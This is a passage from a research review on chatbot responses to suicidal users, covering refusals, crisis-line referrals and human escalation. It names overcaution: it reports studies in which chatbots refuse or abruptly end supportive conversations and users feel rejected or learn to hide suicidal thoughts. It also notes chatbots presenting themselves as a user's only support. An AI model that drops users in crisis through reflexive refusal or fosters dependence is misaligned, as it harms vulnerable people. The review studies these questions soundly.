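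A refusal can also worsen the problem the user came with. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, analyzed 290 accounts of bad experiences with chatbots from 279 people who had lived with mental health problems. They listed 19 harmful behaviors, including "denial of service". One participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot refused without fully explaining why or acknowledging the problem.

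The researchers also combined several accounts into short fictional stories. In one, Jane is recovering from alcohol dependence and asks a chatbot late at night how to manage her cravings until she can see her therapist. It tells her to contact a hotline or a professional. She rephrases the question, gets the same answer, and takes it to mean that she can't cope on her own. Jane's story shows how a correct referral could hurt someone, but it didn't happen to any one person. The survey included only people who had had a bad experience, so its results can show types of harm but not how common they are.

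### Feeling like a burden

The interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner introduced in 2005, offers one reason why a rejection could be dangerous. In this theory, two painful states together can lead to a desire for suicide. One is perceived burdensomeness, which Saltz and Leibowicz illustrate with the statement "These days I think I am a burden on society". The other is thwarted belongingness, or feeling disconnected from other people. Joiner argued that acting on the desire also requires an acquired capability, a lower fear of death and higher tolerance of pain that people can develop through repeated painful or frightening experiences.

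A refusal could make users feel like more of a burden. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden anyone. If the chatbot turns these users away, they may conclude that they are too much even for software. One professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed expected someone who was already hopeless to think that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A refusal can also damage a user's sense of belonging. One user became angry and sad when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him, and said "I felt like I was losing a friend".

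Applying the theory in this way is plausible but untested, because nobody in these studies measured either state before and after a refusal. The theory concerns relationships with people, and rejection by a machine may hurt less, although another user felt betrayed despite knowing that "it was just the machine with safety protocols". Ma and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the theory in 2016 and found good support for a link between perceived burdensomeness and suicidal thoughts, but weaker support for other predictions, including the claim that the two states act in combination. Even if a refusal did strengthen someone's desire to die, the theory would not predict an attempt unless the person also had the capability.

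The theory also gives reason to worry about chatbots that never refuse. A person who feels cut off from others may find a chatbot so comforting that they stop trying to reconnect with people and become more isolated over time. Nepal and colleagues found that the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots.

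### Learning to hide suicidal thoughts

Users can learn from refusals to leave things out of their messages. A.D., a 25-year-old American whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed, could not understand why a chatbot had flagged one of his messages. He began to avoid anything that might be flagged again, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". Someone who had a similar experience after mentioning suicide might keep using the chatbot every night but write only about being tired. The chatbot would then be much less likely to recognize the danger.

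A refusal can also make users feel watched. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who had been telling a chatbot how alcohol affected him more as he got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it.

People also hide suicidal thoughts from human therapists. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients who had done this why they did. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all a forced hospital stay, while shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. A chatbot that shows a fixed message doesn't send anyone to a hospital, so the comparison is limited. But most of these clients kept quiet because they feared what would happen if they were honest, and with a hard stop, users who disclose suicidal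 thoughts always lose the conversation.

Therapists can sometimes repair the damage. One psychologist told Tang and colleagues that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and decides to tell her nothing more. She can then use their relationship to rebuild trust, but she doubted an AI could do the same. A chatbot that repeats a fixed message makes no attempt to rebuild trust. Heston's tests of counseling chatbots on GPT-3.5 suggest how this could go wrong, because most of them resumed the conversation once the simulated patient sounded less at risk.

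If users hide their thoughts, the operator's statistics also become misleading. Suppose 1,000 users a week mention suicide to a chatbot, and after the operator introduces a hard stop, 300 of them learn not to. The weekly count falls to 700 although nobody has got better. The operator could easily mistake this for success, especially if it judges the policy by how many conversations its classifier flags.

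### Where people go after a refusal

A company that ends a conversation presumably hopes that the user will turn to a person instead. The few accounts of what users did next are not encouraging. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave her some guidance but less depth than she wanted. Her conversations were partly about religious practice, so she may not be typical of someone in crisis. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, a chatbot had repeatedly told one respondent to call a helpline. The respondent did not call and went to sleep without having reached anyone, though sleep may have been what they needed.

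Switching is easy, and users can't know in advance how careful the next chatbot will be. Nepal and colleagues counted how many times a simulated user could decline outside help before a chatbot stopped recommending it, up to a maximum of ten. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers tested the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may have, so the apps could differ less. Still, a user who is tired of hearing about a crisis line could quickly find a chatbot that drops the subject, and might also find one that handles the conversation much worse.

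Other users may seek no help at all. Nepal and colleagues describe a pattern called help negation, in which people with the worst symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If this holds for people a chatbot has just turned away, those in the most danger would be the least likely to call the number on the screen.

### The case for refusing

Some users later decided the refusal was right. The man who felt he was losing a friend told Tang and colleagues that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance" and that he wished he had listened sooner. When a chatbot refuses him now, he takes it as a sign that he is getting too worked up and starts to feel better. But he considers himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. The user who had felt betrayed eventually accepted that the refusal was a safety measure, but still felt that nobody could help.

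Many of the professionals preferred a chatbot that defers to human care over one that gives unpredictable advice. One cited the duty to do no harm and said nobody knows how a user will interpret what an AI writes. She acknowledged that a refusal could look like giving up on the user, but said any other reply could be misread too. Another argued that a clinician, unlike an AI, can observe a person's mood.

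Some people who have lived with mental health problems also want chatbots to limit their help. Chandra and colleagues held workshops with seven of them, who recommended that a chatbot explain its limits and then disengage safely, particularly when someone wants medical advice. One participant thought that only a model built for mental health and studied for a long time should discuss the subject at all.

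A helper who stays in the conversation can also be unsafe. Iftikhar and colleagues recreated counseling sessions with a language model, which abruptly ended the conversation when the client mentioned depression, self-harm or suicide. The human peer counselors in the original sessions kept talking, but they were not trained to handle a crisis and failed to refer clients who needed more help. One described self-harm as a common response to stress, which a psychologist who reviewed the session judged inappropriate.

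These are better reasons for recommending human help than for ending the conversation. One professional who discussed referrals in a workshop with Tang and colleagues warned that only giving a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". The workshop members also wanted chatbots to respond with empathy and ask what the user needed before disengaging.

### Whether ending the conversation is itself a harm

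When Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be a harm, they have in mind cases where the AI had an opportunity to help. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person in crisis is relying on a chatbot for support.
2. The operator's system has recognized the crisis.
3. The chatbot has a safe way to continue.
4. Ending the conversation leaves the person worse off than continuing would.

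If all four are true, the operator has arguably left the user worse off than if it had never offered help. It is like sitting down with someone crying on a bench, listening to their story and walking off partway through. The person has exposed something painful, been rejected for it, and perhaps lost time they could have spent calling a friend.

The psychologists who reviewed Iftikhar and colleagues' sessions partly agreed. One wrote that ethics codes specifically forbid abruptly abandoning a person in distress, and the reviewers thought the abrupt endings "did more damage than when the session started". However, the client's lines came from transcripts of earlier conversations with humans, so no client reacted to the refusal and the reviewers could only predict the damage.

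All three psychologists also thought the model was right not to attempt help beyond its expertise, but they objected that it stopped coldly and abruptly. One noted that it gave no crisis number. Under ethics codes, psychologists may end treatment but should prepare the client and suggest other providers where they can. A hard stop with a crisis number meets half of that standard. The codes don't bind software, but they suggest that how a conversation ends matters as much as whether it ends. The instructions in *PsychEthicsBench* for the model that grades replies are consistent with this view, stating that a refusal is not itself an ethical violation.

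The third step is the hardest to establish. In the difficult tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025, their newest models met the companies' own standards in 70% to 91% of cases. Continuing was therefore usually acceptable, but an operator can't know beforehand which conversations will go wrong. However, the step requires only that some safe way to continue exists, and a scripted set of safety questions would count. An operator that could offer one but chose a hard stop can't justify that choice by saying that letting the model write freely is risky.

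The user's distress is real, and the company operating the chatbot has a relationship with the user as a customer, even if, as some would object, the software itself can't abandon anyone. It is fair to argue that a person should never come to rely on a chatbot so heavily that losing it devastates them. This is a reason to discourage dependence from the start, but it doesn't help someone who is already dependent and in crisis.

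The argument holds against a company that ends conversations it could safely continue. It fails when the chatbot is likely to give dangerous replies and the operator has nothing safer to offer. Ending the conversation may then be the least bad choice, though it can still hurt the user.

### What researchers have yet to measure

None of these studies measured whether refusals raise or lower the number of suicide attempts. They had few participants, all volunteers, and many had never received a refusal while suicidal. Siddals and colleagues admitted only people who had had at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more about their mental health. Studies of current users like this one miss people who never came back after a chatbot turned them away the first time. Some of those people may have suffered badly, while others may have called a therapist the next morning and no longer needed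 a chatbot.

Larger versions of the same studies would not settle the question, because attempts are rare even among people with suicidal thoughts. Suppose 0.5% of the people who mention suicide to a chatbot attempt it within a month, and a hard stop raises this to 0.6%. Researchers would need about 86,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to find out what happened to those people after the conversation, which they can't do from chat logs.

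The largest chatbot companies have enough users for such a study, but randomly assigning people in crisis to a hard stop would be difficult to justify. Companies change their crisis replies anyway, so they could introduce a change in some regions before others and compare the results. They could also measure effects that appear sooner and are much more common than suicide attempts. With users' consent, a company could ask them the next day how distressed they felt after the conversation, whether they had contacted anyone, and whether they would tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts again.

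## Whether pointing people to a crisis line gets them help

A crisis number helps only if it works where the user lives, the user contacts the service, someone answers, and the user is better off afterward. Companies that end a conversation with someone in crisis usually defend the decision by pointing to the number in their last message, but people drop out at every step, as in the example below. The first percentage comes from the tests by Nepal and colleagues, and the others are invented.

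| Step | Share who get through | Users left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows a referral | 99.7% | 997 |
| The number works where the user lives | 90% | 897 |
| The user makes contact | 10% | 90 |
| A counselor answers | 90% | 81 |
| The user feels better afterward | 80% | 65 |

Showing a referral every time would help fewer than one additional person in 1,000, whereas raising the share of users who contact a crisis line from 10% to 20% would double the number helped. Yet many audits, and the state laws that require referrals, deal mainly with whether the chatbot shows a referral.

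### Whether the number is right and easy to use

In tests of leading chatbots by Nepal and colleagues, 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The researchers did not record whether the details were correct. They also sent every message from Virginia, so the result can't show how well a chatbot serves someone in Poland or Kenya.

According to Zuromski and colleagues, a 2025 audit of 29 chatbots by Pichowicz and others found that most gave emergency resources but often got the details wrong. A person who has struggled to work up the courage to call may not look for a second number if the first one fails.

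Even with a correct number, the user has to leave the chat, dial, wait, and tell a stranger what they have just told the chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues note that some companies now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat. Nobody has publicly reported whether this leads more young people to use a crisis line.

### How many people act on a referral

Most evidence on whether people use crisis lines they are shown comes from settings other than chatbots. Nepal and colleagues cite a trial of Google advertisements as evidence that only a minority of people who see a crisis line advertised while searching about suicide call it. Ajmani and colleagues call such referrals "largely ineffective" at getting people to use helplines. But some of the people searching are students or worried parents who have no reason to call.

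A Dutch example avoids that problem. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had found the helpline's website and answered questions about their thoughts. Someone who opened a chatbot to talk, without looking for a helpline, may be even less willing to call one.

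There is little direct evidence on chatbots. Zuromski and colleagues point out that chatbots had referred the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed to crisis lines, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. The survey was too small to establish how often referrals work. Chatbot companies could learn much more by counting how many users tap a number or a link, but outside researchers can't see those records.

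Surveys of the general public also suggest low use. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a national survey from June 2023, about a year after 988 replaced a ten-digit number. Adults with serious psychological distress in the previous month were much more likely to have used 988 for themselves than those with no distress (6% compared with 0.2%), but few had done so. Some people had never heard of it. In that survey, 42% of adults recognized 988 after reading a description, while in a survey two months earlier, which asked about "the new 3-digit line 988", only 18% recognized it. Seeing the number in a chat is therefore useful to people who don't know it.

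### What happens when someone makes contact

Referring someone to a crisis line can only help if someone answers. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, the average wait across 988's calls, texts and chats was 42 seconds in August 2022, down from two and a half minutes a year earlier. That is fast, but the figure is four years old, and waits may be longer at busy hours.

Demand has also grown. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* reports 8.3 million contacts between June 2024 and July 2025, or roughly 600,000 a month. If chatbots persuaded another 100,000 people a month to contact 988, it would need about a sixth more capacity to keep answering as quickly. A company that plans to send many more users to a crisis line should warn its operators first, and arguably help pay for the counselors.

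People who get through usually feel better by the end of the call. In an evaluation published in 2007, Madelyn Gould and others assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines. The callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Among the 380 callers the researchers reached again in the following weeks, hopelessness and pain had fallen further.

These results don't establish that the calls helped, because people call when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few hours or weeks later anyway. The evaluation had no group of similar people who didn't call, and it lost touch with about two-thirds of the callers. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review of research published up to May 2018, accepted studies without a comparison group and still concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking.

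Gould and others later monitored 1,507 calls while the American network was introducing a training course in suicide intervention. Their study is one of 24 in the scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. Callers were more likely to feel less depressed and less suicidal by the end of the call if their counselor had taken the course. The passage of time can't easily explain that difference, because time passed for both groups. What the counselor does during the call seems to matter, though the study can't show how the callers would have felt without any call.

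Many callers also need treatment after the call, and often they don't get it. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) reports that in the 2007 evaluation, only 35% of suicidal callers who received a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later. The scoping review describes a study of 376 callers in which 44% of those with a referral went on to use mental health care. People with health insurance and those already in treatment were more likely to do so. When a chatbot refers people to a crisis line, which then refers them to a clinic, some drop out at each referral.

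It is much harder to tell whether 988 lowers suicide rates. Comparing rates before and after the number started in July 2022 would mix its effect with other changes, including the aftermath of the pandemic. Comparing states works better, because call volume rose in every state but by different amounts. If suicides fell most where contacts rose most, that would be evidence of an effect, although states that promoted 988 heavily may also have improved other services. Even a clear effect would not by itself justify a hard stop, because a person who reads the number and closes the app has not received the service.

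### Trials that address people's reasons for not calling

If most people who need a crisis line don't contact it, a chatbot could ask them why. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested this idea on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see those situations differently. In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. The researchers then followed the 1,580 whose posts the app's classifiers and moderators identified as possible crises.

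Everyone in this group saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Users in the control group then carried on as usual. Those in the treatment group first had to say how likely they were to try one of the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest of the treatment group saw a menu of common concerns and could tap any of them to read a reply of two or three sentences.

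The most common concern, chosen by 53.1%, was "I just want to chat". Another 42.5% didn't want the police called, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, and 19.7% didn't trust professionals. Having no phone came fifth, at 13.7%. Users who worried about the police could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

A median of 11 hours later, users reported whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group had tried one, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). About one more person used a crisis service for every 11 who received the intervention.

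Only 41.3% of users answered the follow-up question. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service lowers the shares to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23. The true effect could be smaller still, because the researchers relied on users' own reports, and people who had just read several encouraging messages may have been more inclined to say yes. Robert Morris, one of the researchers, co-founded Koko.

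The intervention was a menu with all its text written in advance, so even an operator that doesn't trust a language model to write its own replies could use it.

In the trial, about a third of the flagged users said that they weren't in crisis or had been writing about someone else. Yet 40.7% of those who then answered the follow-up reported having used a crisis service, so some people deny a crisis while they are in one. Users also preferred texting. In the treatment group, 18.5% had used a crisis text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. Koko's users were mostly young and were already typing when the list appeared, so an older group might choose differently.

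Van der Burgt and colleagues tried something similar on the Dutch helpline's self-test in late 2022, with a less encouraging result. They randomized 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. They asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counselor. The control group read general advice, while the intervention group read a message tailored to their reason, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help. Both groups could then choose between a button for the helpline and a button to leave.

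Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who read the tailored message rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline later 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale. These results are consistent with a review cited by Nepal and colleagues, which found that programs to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes to it but not, on average, their behavior.

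The two trials may conflict less than they seem. In the Koko trial, the control group never had to think about what was stopping them. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered that question and saw a direct link, so the comparison tested only the tailored text. About a third of each group then chose the helpline. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the contact page. Even if nobody who left the study early made contact, 20% and 24% of the groups would still have done so. Asking the question and offering a button may do more than tailoring the text. This is only a guess, because people who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click, and nobody randomized the question or the button.

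Other groups are working on the same problem. Social media platforms often show a hotline automatically when someone searches for or posts about suicide, and Cohen, Dobias and colleagues tested a single-session intervention in that setting in a randomized trial (*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, 2023). Zuromski and colleagues consider this trial and the Koko trial promising, but Morris was an author of both, so an independent replication would be valuable. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues built a tool that uses if-then rules to address people's reasons for not contacting services such as 988 (*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 2024). Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues are adapting a one-session program for people with schizophrenia and related disorders, who have a high risk of suicide but seldom use crisis lines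 (*Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement*, 2026).

Nobody has yet tested whether a generative chatbot can do this well. A language model could respond to reasons that aren't on a menu, but it could also argue with the user or make false promises about the crisis line.

### What chatbots do when a user says no

If so few people act on a referral, users will often turn one down. Nepal and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how chatbots respond when that happens, holding 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Every conversation opened with one of 15 disclosures adapted from the Columbia scale, five for each of three levels: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined with the next of ten scripted refusals, such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking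 to you." Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or the refusals ran out, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

In 99.7% of the 2,550 conversations, the first reply contained a referral. The chatbots differed only in persistence, the number of times they kept recommending help after a refusal. Their averages ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. In 27.4% of conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

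The most expensive models were no more persistent than the others. Persistence varied far more with the chatbot than with the user's level of risk, which made only a modest difference. Chatbots kept going for an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to die and 4.27 after a statement of intent.

The table covers six of the chatbots. The first four columns give percentages of replies after a refusal, and the last gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot recommended help again after the subject changed.

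| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about barriers | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Renewed the referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5 | 1.6 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 12.2 | 79.9 | 96.7 | 8.0 |
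| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Repeatedly telling a user to get help is not enough. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in almost every reply but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. A user who won't call a crisis line because they fear the police learns nothing from seeing the number again, and may end the conversation, leaving nobody talking to them.

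Dropping the subject after a refusal also fails, because people in crisis can change their minds within minutes and a first refusal is often not final. A chatbot that says "I'm here" and never mentions anyone else also makes it easier for the user to rely on it alone. Claude Opus 5.5 was the quickest to drop the referral, but it asked about safety in every reply and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed, so it did better than its persistence score of 0.01 suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro renewed the referral in only 1.3% of conversations.

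GPT-5.6 Luna kept urging users to get help, asked about their safety and offered to continue the conversation. But like nearly all the other chatbots, it seldom asked what was stopping them from getting help, which was the main omission. Across all 17 chatbots, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked about barriers to seeking it. Under the Question, Persuade, Refer framework, a helper who is told "no" tries to understand the obstacle and help the person get around it. The chatbots mostly repeated the referral or gave up on it.

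Chatbots may simply be more inclined to make suggestions than to ask questions. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave therapists and chatbots the same two scripted scenarios, one of which came to involve suicidal thoughts. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made three suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. Those chatbots date from May 2024, but the 2.0% figure suggests that the habit has lasted, at least for referrals.

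In all five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions that Nepal and colleagues tested, the newer version was less persistent. Average persistence fell most in the two OpenAI lines, by about half, while Claude's was already low and couldn't fall much further. The researchers couldn't tell why newer versions were less persistent. Companies may have trained their models to accept a user's refusal, perhaps after complaints about repetitive crisis messages. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that an update has made its chatbot safer in this respect.

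The study has limitations. The simulated user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, whereas real people hesitate, explain themselves and sometimes give in. The conversations were all in English, and consumer apps may behave differently from the bare models tested.

The measurements of persistence are fairly solid, since two language models separately judged whether each reply contained a referral and agreed 98.6% of the time. More subjective judgments are less reliable. When several models coded the same sample of 200 replies, the study's main judge classified 35% as presenting the chatbot as the user's support, while Claude Opus 5 classified only 14.5% that way. The strong link between stopping referrals early and presenting the chatbot as the user's support is therefore less certain than a correlation of −0.80 suggests.

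Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The study measured what chatbots wrote, with no real users deciding whether to call. A chatbot that asked once about barriers and then waited might connect more people to help than one that persisted through ten refusals.

### Whether a warm handoff would work better

A warm handoff, in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a counselor, would remove several of the steps at which people drop out. The user wouldn't have to find the right service or dial, and with their permission the counselor could read what they had already written.

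Zuromski and colleagues note that American suicide prevention policy recommends continuity of care for people at high risk, but nobody has established whether warm handoffs from chatbots improve outcomes. A developer would also have to decide what happens when no counselor is free, and who is responsible for the user during the wait. A failed transfer could be worse than giving out a phone number, because the user would have agreed to talk to someone and then reached no one.

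The nearest evidence comes from hospitals. In 2018, Stanley and others compared two groups of patients at emergency departments for American veterans. One group received usual care, and the other made a safety plan and then got follow-up calls from staff. The second group had about twice the odds of attending outpatient mental health treatment over the next six months. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the plan may have helped as much as the calls. But the result suggests that people are more likely to reach the next helper if the previous one stays in touch until they do.

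Koko users' reasons for avoiding crisis services suggest which of them a handoff would help. It could suit many of the 53.1% who just wanted to chat, since they could keep typing in the same window. It would do much less for the 42.5% who didn't want the police called, and might frighten them more, because a transfer makes people feel they have already lost control of what happens.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants with more severe clinical problems had a weaker preference for having a chatbot escalate a crisis. An automatic transfer could therefore drive away the people at highest risk, whom it is meant to protect. Fewer of them would leave if the chatbot asked first and explained who would join the conversation and what that person could see.

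### What a good referral contains

Evidence of varying strength supports four features of a good referral. The chatbot names a service that works where the user is, offers more than one way to contact it, lets the user do so with one tap, and asks what might stop them from reaching out.

A crisis line number is useless if it doesn't work in the user's country. A chatbot that doesn't know where the user is can ask, or link to an international directory. Matching the service to the problem also helps. Koko did this by showing an eating disorder organization to people struggling with eating.

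There is also a good case for offering people a choice of ways to reach a crisis line. Koko users turned to text lines more than three times as often as hotlines, and some had no phone. A teenager who shares a bedroom can text without being overheard, while someone who can't bear to type any more may prefer to talk.

One-tap contact could plausibly help people get help, but it is less well tested. It removes a step, and about a third of the people who finished the Dutch trial used the helpline button. But the researchers didn't compare the button with a number people had to dial.

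Asking what might stop the user from contacting a crisis line has the best experimental support, though it comes from one trial with a modest effect and heavy dropout. For someone in the United States, the referral might read: "You can text or call 988 from here at any hour, and we can keep talking too. Is there anything that would make it hard to contact them tonight?" What the chatbot should say next depends on the answer. Someone who thinks their problems aren't serious enough, the most common reason in the Dutch trial, needs to hear that they can call even if they aren't about to act on suicidal thoughts. Someone exhausted by explaining themselves might want help writing the first text.

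The chatbot also has to answer honestly. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked honesty above warmth. If a user asks whether a crisis line could send the police, the chatbot should say that this happens rarely, not that it never happens. False reassurance might persuade the user to call once, but the user could then lose trust in both the chatbot and the crisis line.

If the user still says no, the chatbot can accept the answer, check that they are safe, and raise the subject again later in a different way. A hard stop can include the first three features, but it ends the conversation before the chatbot can respond to the user's reason for not calling.

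Companies could test these features much more easily than they could test the effect of a hard stop on suicide attempts. Every user would get a referral, so it would be easier to justify assigning different versions at random. Contact with a service is also far more common than an attempt. If 10% of users now tap through to a crisis line and a better referral would raise that to 12%, a company would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a widely used chatbot could recruit that many in days. It would also have to work with the crisis line to find out how many taps led to conversations, since some people will close the window before anyone answers.

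## Bringing in a human being

A referral leaves the user to make contact. An operator can instead have its own clinicians call the user, transfer the conversation to a crisis service, alert a friend or parent, or send emergency services. All four take more preparation than showing a phone number, because someone has to be on duty and usually needs a way to reach the user outside the app.

### How Sona's clinicians contact users

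The most detailed account of the first method concerns Sona, a purpose-built chatbot that talks with users about their well-being by voice or text. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested a procedure in which counselors contacted users who reported suicidal thoughts. They ran it in April and July 2026 with two separate groups of American adults, whom they recruited through the research platforms Prolific and CloudResearch. A case could go through seven steps:

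1. Before asking about suicide, the app told users that a member of the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised concerns.
2. Users filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Its last question asks how often they have thought they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves. Any answer except "not at all" set off an alert.
3. A pop-up told the user that someone from Sona would be in touch, and gave crisis resources such as 988 to use in the meantime.
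4. The alert appeared in the clinical team's Slack channel. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji and phoned the user.
5. The clinician asked four screening questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A "yes" to any of them led to a fifth question: "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?"
6. After any "yes", the clinician assessed the user's safety and, where appropriate, wrote a safety plan with them.
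7. If the user was having suicidal thoughts at that moment, the clinician tried to keep them on the phone while a colleague called their emergency contact. The team could arrange transport to an emergency department, or ask local services to check on someone whose safety it could not confirm.

When nobody answered the phone, the clinician emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over the next three days.

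In July the researchers added text messages and extended staffing from business hours to 24 hours a day, five days a week. Conversations could now also trigger alerts. After each conversation ended, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 checked the transcript for signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. In a separate test on conversations labeled by clinical experts, it flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged two of the 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. But because the check runs only after a conversation ends, someone who keeps typing for two hours after disclosing suicidal thoughts is in contact only with the chatbot during that time.

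| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who raised an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |
| Completed screenings by a clinician | 22 | 71, with 53 people |
| Screenings that found current suicidal thoughts | 0 | 1 |

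The clinicians responded quickly, although the July average covers only the 91 alerts for which the researchers could calculate a response time. Getting an answer was much harder. Text messages probably helped, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts in July came by text. But people in July raised 1.65 alerts each on average, so the clinicians had more chances to reach each person. They got through on 35% of alerts in July and 31% in April, a much smaller improvement than the one in the table.

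Many users gave the clinicians more reassuring answers than they had given the app. In April, 15 of the 22 people who completed the screening said no to all four questions, and 30 of the 71 screenings in July were negative. This is partly because the app's questionnaire also counts passing thoughts of being better off dead. Some people may also find it easier to admit suicidal thoughts on a form than to a stranger on the phone.

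Of the 172 people who raised an alert in July, 15 (9%) got a safety plan. Some of the others didn't need one, and 60% of those the clinicians reached were already getting mental health care. Nobody knows whether the 99 people the clinicians never reached needed a plan.

Only one user in either phase needed emergency help. This person had raised an alert at the start of July's study, but the team couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. A month later the person raised another alert, didn't answer the phone but replied to text messages, and described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. They declined to make a safety plan, and their emergency contact didn't answer. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The person denied suicidal intent, received information about local services and stayed at home. The team would probably not have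 learned of the danger by phone alone, which is a good reason to offer text.

The researchers interviewed seven people who had raised alerts. They generally appreciated the contact, and one said "I felt like people were concerned about me". Several were surprised that a person had really called, including some who remembered the app's warning. All seven had agreed to talk, so the interviews don't show how people who ignored the calls felt about them.

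The study measured whether the procedure could work in practice, and it had no comparison group. In July, 45 of the 83 people who had screened positive at the start and answered the questionnaire again a month later no longer reported suicidal thoughts. Many would have improved in a month without a call. The researchers list affiliations with Digital Therapeutics, Inc., and the medical school at the University of California, Los Angeles. They describe the procedure as Sona's standing safety protocol, so the study looks like a company's account of its own service.

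### Therabot's version

Therabot, the generative chatbot whose 2025 trial excluded people with active suicidal ideation, has a similar design with an important difference in timing. According to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, when Therabot's crisis classifier detects danger during a conversation, a button flashes that connects the user to 988, the Crisis Text Line or 911. A member of the care team also calls or texts to assess the user and connect them to more intensive care if needed. Meanwhile, Therabot keeps talking to the user and tries to help with the crisis.

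Therabot keeps talking to the user even if they ignore the button and won't answer the care team. Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth psychologist who helped develop it, told Hepburn that he would much rather people keep "something they're already willing to engage with", and that shutting down the conversation could do serious harm. He also acknowledged that the classifier sometimes flags people who talk about death but don't intend to act.

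The Sona study gives this design some support. In July, 55 of the 99 people the clinicians never reached kept talking to the chatbot, having 546 more conversations. A hard stop would have closed the one channel these people were still using. An operator could make better use of that channel by having the chatbot ask, when the user next opens the app, whether they saw the missed call and would prefer a text. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying chatbot prompts as a way to follow up, but did not test them.

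Therabot's research team could manage the 15 safety concerns in its trial of 210 people, but an operator with many more users has to work out how many staff it needs.

### How many clinicians it would take

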